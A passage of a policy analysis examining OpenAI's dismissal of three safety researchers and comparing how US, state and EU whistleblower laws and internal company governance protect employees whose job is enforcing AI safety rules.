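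OpenAI responded publicly to the letter on 9 October. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reports that the company said a "thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies. OpenAI denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, and said its work requires a high degree of trust, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

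OpenAI told NPR that the three had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It also shared an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The leader strongly agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' letter: keep working with outside assessors, keep models monitorable, and support open discussion between OpenAI's safety staff and outsiders.

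If the three did repeatedly break rules, OpenAI had an ordinary reason to dismiss them. It may also have good reasons not to publish the details, since describing a leaked design, for instance, would spread it further. But those reasons do not explain why OpenAI gave Korbak nothing in writing, if his account is correct, because he presumably already knows what he told METR.

OpenAI's public explanation has been vague, but it has not clearly changed. The closest thing to a change is in how the company has described METR's role. Korbak says OpenAI told him that his communication with METR was the only reason for his dismissal. Forlini reports that when OpenAI described a pattern of misconduct, it did not link the dismissals to METR. OpenAI may have left METR out to avoid embarrassing an organisation it still worked with. But if it meant that Korbak's dealings with METR played no part, the explanation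 he says he received was wrong.

### The letter from Congress

On 29 October, twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives, led by Casar, wrote to Altman about the dismissals. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups and oversight bodies. Constantin reports that the members sent 11 sets of questions, with answers due by 13 November, and asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information.

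The lawmakers called the three "apparent whistleblowers" and wrote that OpenAI had fired them for sharing information with an outside safety group. That is more than the public evidence shows. OpenAI denies dismissing anyone for raising concerns, and the three deny sharing anything confidential.

OpenAI does not appear to have published an answer by early December. Individual members of Congress cannot force a company to answer their letter, but a committee could subpoena the same records.

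### Whether they were enforcers

None of the three jobs, as publicly described, clearly involved enforcement. Korbak studied why monitorability had fallen and gave information to an outside assessor, but it was the assessor that judged OpenAI. Balesni negotiated commitments that might later become rules, which is different from enforcing rules.

Balesni's tests of models come closer to enforcement. If OpenAI required those tests before a release and he had to report failures, he was an enforcer for that part of his job. Wang would also qualify if a product team needed an adequate safety case to launch and she could rule one inadequate. Forlini calls her a programme manager, which could mean she judged safety cases or only organised the people who wrote them.

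According to The Wall Street Journal, the three campaigned inside OpenAI for AI systems that outsiders can examine. OpenAI could have retaliated against them for raising concerns even if none of them enforced safety rules. But their case is weaker evidence about retaliation against enforcers than the headlines suggest, because nobody has reported that any of them blocked a launch or found that a colleague had broken a safety policy.

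### What caused each dismissal

The timing of the dismissals does little to show whether they resulted from a leak investigation or were retaliation. The three had campaigned for monitorability since before they joined OpenAI, so there is no single objection whose date can be compared with that of the dismissals. OpenAI dismissed them a month after the article about Astra, which fits a search for a leak but also fits retaliation over Astra, since the design became a public controversy at the same time.

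| Person | Conduct the person accepts | Main dispute | Most useful undisclosed record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Talking to METR as its technical contact | Whether he told METR anything the rules then forbade | His messages to METR, with the rules in force when he sent them |
| Balesni | Talking to outside groups about monitorability | Whether he shared anything confidential without approval | The documents he shared and his managers' replies |
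| Wang | Opening a sensitive email in an executive's account | Whether it happened once, by accident | The mailbox's access log and her requests to IT |

Korbak's account comes closest to meeting the contributing-factor test, which requires only that an objection be one of the reasons for a dismissal. If OpenAI dismissed him for how he talked to METR, and he was partly talking about dangers in OpenAI's models, then raising concerns may have contributed. But "the way I communicated" could also refer to sending a file without permission. In that case, if OpenAI would also have dismissed an engineer for sending an equally sensitive file to a supplier, Korbak's safety work was probably not why he lost his job.

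METR has its own copies of whatever Korbak sent, so both METR and OpenAI could check his account. METR declined to comment to NPR.

Balesni's case depends more on what his managers approved. It is hard to negotiate limits on a type of model design without hinting at what your own company is building, and executives can support such a negotiation but still object to a particular document. Balesni says he removed sensitive details, but a security team may disagree with an employee about what is sensitive. Leopold Aschenbrenner had a similar dispute with OpenAI in 2024 over a document he thought he had made safe to share. OpenAI's case would be much weaker if a manager had approved in writing the versions Balesni sent, and stronger if he sent a draft that nobody had approved.

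If Wang's account is complete, dismissing her looks very harsh. Most employers would probably give a warning to an employee who opened one email by mistake and reported it at once, especially if the IT department had failed to remove the employee's access. OpenAI might have had another motive, or it might know of more violations, as it says it does. A log showing that she opened dozens of the executive's messages would make its explanation much more convincing.

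It is also harder to identify which concern OpenAI would have been punishing Wang for. Her support for pacing is an unlikely reason on its own, because hundreds of her colleagues signed the same letter and there is no report of OpenAI dismissing them. But she was more prominent than most of them and had campaigned with Korbak and Balesni on monitorability.

Another possibility is that OpenAI believed the three had leaked Astra's design, could not prove it, and dismissed them for lesser breaches. That would explain why it cited such different conduct for people it dismissed together, and it fits Balesni's impression that the company was accusing him of a leak. The stated reasons would then be a pretext, and if OpenAI suspected the wrong people, it treated them unfairly. But the dismissals would be retaliation only if OpenAI suspected or punished the three because of the concerns they had raised.

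The most useful record for all three cases would be the security team's list of whom it investigated and why. Suppose 60 employees knew about the design and 12 of them had campaigned against it. If the team had picked three of the 60 at random, the chance that all three were campaigners would be less than 1%. But a search for a leak to outsiders would sensibly start with employees who had talked to outsiders. If 15 employees had done so, including all 12 campaigners, three picked at random from that group would all be campaigners 48% of the time.

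The public accounts do not show whether OpenAI checked anyone else's phone. The case for retaliation would be much weaker if it also questioned engineers who knew the design and had never criticised it, and much stronger if it questioned only the critics when others had the same knowledge and as much outside contact.

### Confidentiality and outside assessment

Outside assessors are useful because they can learn things a company would not publish, so the employees who help them have to handle secrets. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion piece co-written with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, criticizes OpenAI for promising to share information with evaluators and then reportedly firing people for allegedly doing so. The writers are not neutral, since they support AI whistleblowers, but the conflict they describe is real.

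Their argument too quickly treats the company's promise as permission for its employees. OpenAI can give METR access to records of an attack without letting employees send METR whatever they like. Permission for Redwood to examine the Hugging Face breach also does not obviously cover a private chat with a Redwood researcher about Astra's design. Secrecy can also serve safety, because competitors might copy a design that makes models both more capable and harder to monitor. The three themselves say that press coverage of the design damaged their work.

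On the other hand, an assessor that receives only what managers have approved may miss what those managers would rather hide. The assessor also needs quick answers, because each question depends on the previous answer. If every reply takes two working days to approve, a chain of ten questions takes four weeks. After the dismissals, an employee in Korbak's position would be wise to get that approval every time.

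OpenAI says its policies were clear, while the three say the company was developing them in real time. Both could be right, because a general rule against sharing sensitive information may be clear without specifying how much an assessor with special access may see. The Hugging Face investigation had no precedent, so gaps in the rules are plausible. But such gaps would mainly help Korbak's case and, to a lesser extent, Balesni's. They have little bearing on Wang's access to an executive's email, and they would not excuse anyone who gave away a model's design.

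Unclear rules also make repeated violations less damning for someone who talks to outsiders all day. Suppose an employee answers 200 of an assessor's questions, and each answer has a 1% chance of breaking a rule whose limits are unclear. He has about a 60% chance of breaking it at least twice, compared with 0.1% for a colleague who deals with outsiders five times. OpenAI could accurately say that the first employee had violated policy more than once even if he was as careful as the second.

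Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI agreed with their recommendations, which is hard to reconcile with its claim that the existing policies were clear, unless the violations had little to do with that work. OpenAI told NPR that some of the violations did not involve such work, but it has not said which.

### Whether colleagues have become more cautious

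The three write that the dismissals and the rumours that followed have made their former colleagues afraid to speak. Wang says the message to everyone still at OpenAI is that they could be next if they raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups. These claims are weak evidence of a chilling effect, because the three had already left the company, have an interest in showing that it acted badly, and do not describe a particular colleague who stayed silent or stopped talking to an assessor.

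The internal memo offers a little indirect support. If nobody had been worried about being dismissed for raising concerns, a research leader would have had less need to tell staff that OpenAI does not do this. But worried employees may still speak up, and Forlini describes continuing conversation and controversy within the company.

Staff will probably still be somewhat cautious. They know that OpenAI dismissed three colleagues, and they have heard that contact with outside groups was the reason in at least two cases. They do not know what those colleagues shared, so an employee who cannot tell which conversations were the problem may avoid all of them.

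OpenAI could test for a chilling effect by using its own records to compare the three months before and after 1 October. It could count how many concerns staff raised and how often they contacted outside assessors without a lawyer or manager involved. A fall in both would suggest a chilling effect, although the end of the Hugging Face investigation would also have reduced contact with METR. Anonymous interviews could help separate the two causes, if employees trusted the interviewer not to tell the company what they had said.

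## Why the law often misses people whose job is enforcement

Some American courts give an employee less protection when reporting problems is part of her job. They treat her reports as ordinary work, which an employer is allowed to penalise if it dislikes them. An internal enforcer makes such reports all the time, so she may have less protection than a colleague from another department who reports the same danger once.

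### Courts that treat a duty report as ordinary work

The best-known ruling concerns Richard Ceballos, a deputy district attorney in Los Angeles. He concluded that the police had seriously misrepresented facts to get a search warrant, and wrote a memo recommending that his office drop the case. His superiors pursued the case anyway. Ceballos said they then moved him to a lesser post, transferred him to another courthouse and denied him a promotion. The office said it had legitimate reasons, such as staffing needs.

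In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), the Supreme Court ruled against Ceballos by five votes to four. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that public employees who make statements as part of their official duties are "not speaking as citizens", so the First Amendment does not protect them from discipline. Ceballos's office had paid for his memo and could judge it like any other work. Justice John Paul Stevens objected that this gave employees a reason to voice their concerns in public before talking to their superiors.

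The First Amendment restrains only the government, so *Garcetti* does not apply to AI companies. But some courts apply a similar idea, called the manager rule, to private employers. In *McKenzie v. Renberg's* (1996), a company dismissed its personnel director soon after she warned that it might be breaking overtime law. A federal appeals court in Denver held that the law did not protect her warning, because watching for such violations was her job. To be protected, she would have had to step outside that role, for example by filing a complaint against the company or helping other employees to file one.

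In 2008, an appeals court in New Orleans explained that the manager rule exists because managers deal with complaints every day, and protecting all of this activity could turn ordinary employment into a "litigation minefield". The concern is reasonable, because even a bad compliance officer writes many reports. But protecting those reports would not guarantee her job, since she would still have to prove that a report helped cause her dismissal. Under the manager rule, courts reject her claim before they consider that question.

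Other courts have refused to apply the rule. In *DeMasters v. Carilion Clinic* (2015), an appeals court in Virginia rejected it for discrimination law because it would not protect the staff best placed to expose discrimination. The same year, the appeals court that covers California declined to adopt a blanket rule for wage complaints. It asked whether the employer had fair notice that a manager was asserting legal rights, and treated her job as one part of the context. In 2010, a Labor Department review board held that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the law at issue in Trevor Murray's case against UBS, can protect an internal auditor's reports even when they are part of the auditor's assigned work.

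The False Claims Act, which covers fraud against the government, has given enforcers less protection. In a 2019 case, a quality-control analyst said she had told her superiors that her company was cheating on federal background checks. The Denver court held that to be protected, someone whose job is to find such problems must do more than report them up the usual chain, because otherwise the employer has no reason to think she is doing more than her job. An enforcer's protection can therefore depend on which statute applies and where she works.

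### What Congress changed for federal employees

Courts had also excluded reports made as part of an employee's job from the law that protects federal whistleblowers. In 1998 an appeals court ruled against an Agriculture Department employee whose job included checking whether farms followed their conservation plans. The court said he was only doing his job when he reported that many did not.

Congress overturned that approach in the Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act of 2012. A disclosure made in the normal course of an employee's duties can now qualify for protection, but the employee must show that the agency acted "in reprisal for" it. Other federal whistleblowers have an easier test, because they only have to show that the disclosure was a contributing factor.

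In 2017 Congress limited the extra requirement to employees whose main job is to regularly investigate and disclose wrongdoing. An engineer who reports a fault in the course of her work can therefore use the easier test, but a full-time investigator must meet the harder one, even though Congress wrote the law to protect reports made as part of the job. One defence of the distinction is that an investigator discloses wrongdoing so often that timing alone is weak evidence of why her agency punished her.

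### Rewards and protection under the Dodd-Frank Act

Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, a whistleblower who reports securities violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can receive 10% to 30% of the money collected if the penalties exceed $1 million. The SEC's rules generally exclude compliance and internal-audit staff from these awards if they learned of the violation through their work. Without that exclusion, an auditor might profit by taking a problem to the SEC instead of getting the company to fix it.

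The rules have three exceptions. Compliance and audit staff can qualify if reporting is necessary to prevent substantial financial harm to the company or its investors, if the company is obstructing an investigation, or if they reported the problem internally and then waited at least 120 days. In 2014 the SEC made its first award to such an employee, more than $300,000, after a company failed to act on an internal report.

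Waiting to report to the SEC has become riskier since *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018). Paul Somers, a vice president at a data-centre company, said it had fired him for reporting suspected securities violations to senior management. He had not told the SEC. The Supreme Court unanimously held that Dodd-Frank's ban on retaliation, which offers double back pay, protects only people who have reported to the SEC. A compliance officer who waits 120 days to qualify for an award doesn't have that protection during the wait.

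An employee who enforces safety rules may still have a claim under Sarbanes-Oxley, which protects internal reports but gives her only 180 days to complain to the Labor Department. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* notes that this law may cover staff at listed companies with AI products if their disclosure involves fraud on shareholders or a breach of SEC rules. Reporting a skipped safety test would qualify only if it involved one of these, for instance because the company had told investors that it ran the test.

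### What the AI laws and bills contain

In June 2025, an expert group convened by California's governor published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which named whistleblower protection as a key way to make AI companies more transparent. Lawmakers have since taken several approaches. The table compares two state laws, the European Union's rules and the main federal bill.

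| | California's SB 53 | New York's general whistleblower law | EU whistleblower directive, applied to the AI Act | Grassley's federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and individual contractors, in any job | Almost anyone who learns of a breach through work | Current and former employees and contractors |
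| What they may report | A catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53 | A breach of any law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A breach of the AI Act, including one that is very likely to happen | A breach of federal law involving AI, a security lapse, or a failure to respond appropriately to a danger |
| Which internal reports count | Those to a manager or to another covered employee who can act | Those to a supervisor | Those made under the directive's rules on internal channels | Those to a manager or anyone with authority to act |
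| Burden of proof | The employee shows that the report contributed, then the company needs clear and convincing evidence | The company can defend itself by showing other grounds | Courts presume retaliation and the company must justify its action | Same as SB 53, at least at the Labor Department |
| Main remedies | Court orders and legal fees | Reinstatement, lost pay, legal fees, a penalty of up to $10,000 and sometimes punitive damages | Interim relief and full compensation under national law | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages and legal fees |

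California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026 and was still in force that December. It forbids developers of the largest AI models to retaliate against a "covered employee" who reports a danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, her superiors, or another covered employee who can investigate or fix it. The danger must come from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

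Covered employees may also report violations of SB 53 itself, which requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to comply with their own published safety frameworks. An enforcer who reports that her company has broken its framework is therefore reporting a breach of state law, even though the company wrote the rule.

Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reports and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Every quarter, they must share the reports with their directors and officers, except those accused in them. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish an annual summary of the reports the office has reviewed, which should give a first idea of how often employees use the law.

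The RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier AI, no longer protects whistleblowers. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 protected employees, contractors, subcontractors and corporate officers who reported safety concerns. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amended version she signed in March 2026 removed those protections. The law firm Davis Polk also lists their absence among the main differences from California's law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

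But New York already had a law that covers employees in every industry. Section 740 of its labour law, set out in the New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*, forbids retaliation for reports "whether or not within the scope of the employee's job duties". It protects employees who report a danger even if no law has been broken, and those who object to a dangerous practice or refuse to take part in it. Before going to a public body, an employee must normally give the company a chance to correct the problem, which an enforcer will usually have done already. New York therefore has the clearest statutory protection for people who report dangers as part of their job, even though it deleted its AI whistleblower clause.

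The European Union's AI Act applies the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to breaches of the act, and under the act's timetable this began on 2 August 2026. The directive covers employees, contractors, shareholders, directors and job applicants, and it counts a "transfer of duties" as retaliation. Once someone shows that she made a report and suffered harm, courts must presume the harm was retaliation unless the employer justifies it. The directive does not exclude reports made as part of someone's job. But it works through national laws, so it mainly helps people who work in Europe, and it generally doesn't cover dangers that breach no EU rule.

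Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in May 2025 with senators from both parties. The Office of Senator Coons (2025), a Democratic co-sponsor, argued that technology companies know far more about the risks of their products than regulators and the public do. In May 2026, the legislation tracker BillTrack50 listed no action since the bill's referral to a Senate committee a year earlier. The bill does not appear to have become law by early December.

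The bill does not mention reports made as part of someone's job. It protects "any lawful act" of providing information, a phrase that Sarbanes-Oxley also uses, so courts could follow the Labor Department's view that an auditor's reports count. But a court that favours the manager rule could read the phrase more narrowly. Congress could prevent that argument by adding New York's short phrase about job duties.

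The bill also explicitly applies the contributing-factor test to complaints at the Labor Department, but does not repeat it for cases that move to federal court after 180 days. Sarbanes-Oxley specifies the test for both. Courts would probably apply it to both under this bill too, but employers could argue for a stricter test in federal court.

In June 2026, Grassley and Coons proposed an amendment that would add nearly the same protections to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. They say the amendment extended protection to contractors, but Grassley's original bill already covers them. The amendment does not appear to have become law by early December either.

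The Great American AI Act, a broad bipartisan draft, also has whistleblower clauses. Sayidali and colleagues say that both it and Grassley's bill protect employees who report internally or externally with a reasonable belief, but they consider Grassley's bill stronger. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, reports that lawmakers drew on the draft for the FRONTIER Act, a bill that proposes audits and transparency reports for frontier developers. A revised FRONTIER Act was still a proposal on 4 December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*.

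### Whether SB 53 favours enforcers over everyone else

SB 53 defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". This reverses the manager rule, since the job that would weaken an enforcer's claim in some courts is what qualifies her for coverage here. The statute doesn't explicitly say that it protects reports made as part of the job, but if it excluded them, it would protect hardly anyone, because dealing with these risks is every covered employee's job.

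The narrow definition partly resulted from a political bargain. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the removal of contractors among the changes lawmakers made to address opposition. Anthropic supported the bill, two technology industry groups opposed it, and three other business groups opposed it unless amended. Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) criticises the late amendments for narrowing eligibility.

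Other employees are better protected than the definition suggests, because SB 53 leaves California's general whistleblower law in place for them. That law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, covers reports that an employee reasonably believes disclose a violation of law, "regardless of whether disclosing the information is part of the employee's job duties" (Justia, *2024 California Code*, 2024). The legislature added those words by amendment, but Advocate Magazine's *This is not a race* notes that many California courts had already protected reports made as part of an employee's job.

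California's Supreme Court made the general law more useful to enforcers in 2023. In *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's, Inc* (Liu, 2023), the court confirmed that the law covers internal reports and held that a report counts even if the recipient already knew about the violation. A reviewer often tells managers about a problem they have already seen, so without that ruling a company could argue that she had disclosed nothing.

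An ordinary engineer who learns that her company has broken its published framework can therefore use the general law, with the same burden of proof as under SB 53. The enforcer's advantage is in reporting a catastrophic danger that involves no violation of the law. If both warn that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and the company has followed all its rules, SB 53 protects only the enforcer.

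SB 53 protects some enforcers better than others. It should cover people who test models for dangerous abilities and security staff who protect model weights. It probably does not cover a product-policy manager who applies rules on sexual content or political campaigning, because breaking those rules is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Ryan Beiermeister's reported concerns about teenagers and ChatGPT's planned "adult mode" would be hard to fit into the definition.

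The narrow definition also makes anonymity harder to protect. SB 53 requires the anonymous channel only for covered employees. If a company limits the channel to those employees, and only four of them worked on a particular model, an anonymous report about that model has at most four likely authors.

A company also has some control over who qualifies because it writes the job descriptions. It could describe a reviewer as a "research adviser" and argue that somebody else was responsible for the risk. A court could consider the work she did rather than her title, but she might have to win that argument before it considered whether the company had retaliated.

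### The four demands of the "Right to Warn" letter

The current and former AI company employees behind the 2024 *Right to Warn* letter thought the existing law had a basic gap. They wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity", whereas many of the risks that concerned them were not yet regulated, as Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, quote them. They therefore asked AI companies to make four commitments:

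1. Not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and not to take away vested financial benefits because of such criticism. OpenAI's exit agreements had prompted this demand.
2. To set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. To support a culture of open criticism, including criticism in public, as long as employees protect trade secrets.
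4. Not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

Lawmakers have only partly met these demands. SB 53 prohibits contracts that stop covered employees from reporting to the authorities, but not contracts that stop them from criticising the company in public. Its anonymous reporting channel goes to the company rather than an independent organisation. Grassley's bill would prevent contracts from waiving the rights it grants, including by requiring private arbitration first.

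The fourth demand goes furthest beyond American law. Bullock and Arnold think Grassley's bill would probably not protect disclosures to the media or to watchdog groups, and SB 53 does not list either as a recipient. The EU directive protects public disclosure in some circumstances, such as when an authority has failed to act on a report in time or when the public is in imminent danger.

The same limits affect employees who work with outside assessors. METR, which examined OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, is neither a government agency nor part of OpenAI, so telling it about a danger would not by itself be a protected disclosure under SB 53 or Grassley's bill. Tomek Korbak says OpenAI dismissed him over his communication with METR, while OpenAI says he violated policies on sensitive information. Even if his account is correct, he would have a stronger claim under either measure if he had first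 raised the same concerns with his manager.

The four demands also suit critics better than enforcers, because they focus on what people may say and to whom, especially after they leave. An enforcer may not want to criticise the company publicly, but she needs to be able to refuse to approve a colleague's launch without losing her position.

### One blocked release under each law

Suppose a San Francisco reviewer employed by a large AI company tests whether its models can carry out cyberattacks. She finds that a new model's safeguards fail and concludes that releasing it would break the company's published framework. She refuses to approve the release, explains why in a memo to her manager, and tells nobody outside the company. The company postpones the launch and fixes the safeguards. A month later it moves her, on the same salary, to a job with no say over releases, and calls this a reorganisation.

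Dodd-Frank would not protect an employee who wrote a memo about failing safeguards but did not report to the SEC. Sarbanes-Oxley would protect her only if the company were listed and her memo also raised a matter such as fraud. She might have a claim, for example, if the company had told investors that the safeguards worked.

SB 53 looks like a better fit. She is probably a covered employee, and the law allows her to report to her manager. But the statute protects reports that the company "has violated" its provisions or that its activities "pose" a catastrophic danger, and her refusal stopped the release before the public was exposed. She could argue that the model was already dangerous inside the company, or that preparing to release it was a dangerous activity. The company would answer that its review process had worked as intended and there was nothing to disclose. An enforcer who stops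 violations early may therefore have a weaker claim than one whom executives overrule.

California's general law may fill this gap. It also forbids retaliation against an employee who refuses to take part in an activity that would result in a violation of a statute, and breaking the published framework violates SB 53. But the reviewer would have to persuade a court that withholding her approval counts as refusing to take part.

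If she succeeds and also shows that the refusal or memo contributed to her reassignment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have moved her anyway. Its case would be much stronger if it had a planning document from before the memo, and weaker if the reorganisation moved nobody else.

SB 53 also has a useful remedy for someone who has lost her authority but not her pay. A judge can issue a temporary order before the trial if there is reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law, and must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees. The order stays in force during an appeal and could return her to reviewing releases within months, whereas Murray's case against UBS took 14 years. The order would not stop the company from disciplining her for something unrelated.

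If she worked in New York, her claim would be simpler in some ways. Section 740 covers an employee who objects to a dangerous practice, even when objecting is her job, and the danger need not be catastrophic. But the company would have an easier defence, because it could show that it acted on other grounds without needing clear and convincing evidence. The amended RAISE Act would not protect her further.

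The EU whistleblower directive's rule on the burden of proof would help an employee in the company's Paris office most. Her reassignment is on the directive's list of harms, and courts would presume that it was retaliation unless the company proved otherwise. Her memo would have to concern an actual or very likely breach of EU law, such as a breach of the AI Act's duty to reduce the systemic risks of the most capable models. The company could still argue that a routine memo to a manager was not a report under the directive's rules on internal channels.

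If Grassley's bill became law, it would cover the San Francisco reviewer and her memo. But its wording about danger requires a "failure to appropriately respond", and the company did respond, by fixing the safeguards. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, warn that this phrase lets employers cite almost any response, however superficial, as a defence. It seems especially unhelpful to enforcers, who usually report a danger before the company has had time to respond. The reviewer also could not rely on the breach of SB 53, because the bill covers only violations of federal law.

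Its double back pay would not help her either, because her salary has not changed. She could ask for her old post back and for compensation for other harm. Gitau and colleagues recommend adding temporary court orders to the bill, which would help someone in her position far more than a larger multiple of lost pay.

When a company fires an enforcer, her largest loss may be her unvested equity. Suppose she loses a $300,000 salary and $3 million in unvested equity, and is out of work for a year. Double back pay would come to $600,000, a fifth of the equity she lost. Gitau and colleagues say that courts have not settled whether employees can recover unvested equity, and recommend that the bill cover it explicitly.

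All these claims would be easier if executives had overruled the reviewer and released the model while its safeguards were still failing. She could then point to a completed breach of the framework, and the company could hardly say it had responded appropriately.

### Trade secrets

Companies have a legitimate interest in keeping model designs and security weaknesses secret. Bullock and Arnold write that if a whistleblower law were too broad, a disgruntled employee could take technical secrets to a competitor and call it a safety report. The usual solution is to restrict who may receive a report. Grassley's bill lists regulators, law enforcement, Congress and people inside the company with the power to act.

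The government has to keep the reports it receives secure. SB 53 exempts reports from covered employees from California's public-records law, and officials must "strongly consider" trade secrets and security before passing a report to other agencies. These precautions reduce the risk of a leak but cannot remove it. A report about how to steal model weights, for instance, would be valuable to a spy wherever it was stored.

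The objection about secrets has little force against protecting internal enforcers who report to their managers as part of their job, because the information never leaves the company. Outside evaluators are a harder case. Gitau and colleagues want the federal bill to protect people to whom a developer gives access under a written agreement, since they may see a company misrepresent its test results. More people would then hold confidential material and be able to report it, though this change would not by itself expand the list of who may receive reports.

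### Reports made in bad faith

An employee who expects to lose her job for poor work could file a safety report to make dismissing her harder. Most of the laws guard against this by protecting only employees who reasonably believe what they report. A New York court can also order an employee to pay the company's legal fees if her case had no basis in law or fact. An employer has a defence if it would have dismissed her anyway, though in California it needs strong evidence of this.

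These safeguards are better at stopping reports of invented dangers than reports of real ones made for selfish reasons. An employee may honestly believe that a model is dangerous and also hope that saying so will save her job. This weakness is probably acceptable, because the danger is the same whatever her motives. The company can protect itself by recording performance problems when they arise, before anyone makes a report.

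Gitau and colleagues propose that courts presume retaliation whenever an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected disclosure, unless the employer can rebut it. This is sensible for an employee who makes one report in her career. But an enforcer, such as a reviewer who reports a danger every month, would always be within 90 days of a report, so the presumption would apply to every adverse decision about her, including a deserved bad review.

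A presumption for enforcers would work better if it depended on a change in treatment, such as removing a reviewer's authority soon after she blocked a major launch. This would be more complicated to write into law and would miss some slow retaliation. But it would address much of the concern behind the manager rule without denying protection to everyone whose job is to report problems.

### Vague standards of danger

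A company may also complain that it cannot tell in advance which reports the law protects. "Substantial and specific danger" has no numerical threshold, and employees at AI companies disagree about how dangerous their models are. If almost any fear qualified, managers might hesitate to overrule a cautious reviewer even when she was wrong.

The phrase is easier to interpret because federal employees have used the same standard for decades. Sayidali and colleagues argue that courts have not required a catastrophe before protecting a warning. In 2010, a federal appeals court ruled on the case of the chief of the US Park Police, who had said publicly that too few officers were patrolling. It held that her warning about traffic safety on a parkway qualified, after considering how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be.

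Those criteria suit dangers like traffic accidents better than some of the dangers AI staff worry about. A release with a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing 100,000 people would cause 100 deaths on average. A judge who gives most weight to likelihood could still call the danger speculative. Bullock and Arnold expect that Grassley's bill would probably not protect reports about highly speculative future harms.

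SB 53 is more precise, but its threshold excludes many serious dangers. An employee who expects a model to cause 40 deaths cannot rely on its catastrophic-risk clause, because the threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The threshold also leaves uncertainty, because reviewers must estimate the number of victims before an accident happens, and two careful reviewers might estimate 20 and 200 deaths from the same flaw.

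Reports that a company has broken a written rule avoid much of this difficulty. A reviewer can show that the framework required a test and that nobody ran it, without proving how many people the model might have harmed. This helps enforcers more than other employees, because applying written rules is their job. But it depends on the company having written rules specific enough to show that it broke them.

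## Ways to protect enforcers inside the company

Company rules can make it harder to punish an enforcer in the first place, whereas a lawsuit may compensate her years later. She needs several such rules, because one that protects her job does not stop colleagues from shunning her or a famous researcher's team from skipping her review.

| Remedy | Weakness it addresses | What AI companies have published |
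|---|---|---|
| Reporting line to the board | Executives who want a launch can bury an objection | OpenAI may pass a safety concern to a board committee; Anthropic sends reports to an executive |
| Board approval before removing an enforcer | The people she refused can dismiss or reassign her | No such rule at OpenAI or Anthropic |
| Pay set outside the product line | Objecting can cost her a bonus or shares | No such rule at OpenAI or Anthropic |
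| Signed register of exemptions | Powerful insiders skip rules without a record | Rules for a few formal exceptions, but not for individual projects |
| Shared or rotating decisions | Colleagues punish the person who refused | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is a committee with one-year terms |
| Internal audit | Nobody notices a missing review | Seven of twelve companies scored zero for it |
| Outside assessors with access to staff | Everyone inside has an interest in the launch | OpenAI began limited pilots in November 2026; Anthropic has promised a programme |

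### Who can remove an enforcer, and who sets her pay

Banks offer a model for the first three remedies. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, recommended in its 2015 corporate governance principles that a bank's chief risk officer have direct access to the board. Under the principles, the board or its risk committee should approve the officer's appointment, dismissal, pay and budget. If the bank removes the officer, it should announce the removal publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor.

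An AI company could apply the same rules to the heads of the teams that enforce its safety rules. The protections would have to cover reassignment and cuts to staff or computing power, because otherwise an executive could keep a reviewer in her job but leave her unable to test anything. A board can't approve every change to a junior reviewer's job, but it could have someone outside the product organization check those changes.

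Board approval helps mainly because an executive must give directors a reason before acting against an enforcer. The company would then find it hard to offer a different reason later. Directors can also ask how the company treated others who did the same thing, and they could notice if a reviewer's first bad appraisal came a week after she blocked a launch.

Most companies could improve their governance a good deal by copying one another. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company would score 75% if it matched the best of the twelve developers on each governance question, while the median company scored 20%. This gap was wider than in any other part of their assessment.

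An enforcer's pay is harder to make independent of the product side of the company. A board committee can base her bonus on the quality of her reviews and ignore feedback from teams whose requests she refused. But if she holds a lot of company shares, she still gains when a launch succeeds and loses unvested shares if she is dismissed. Paying her more in cash and less in shares would reduce both effects, though good reviewers may not want the job if colleagues' shares could triple in value.

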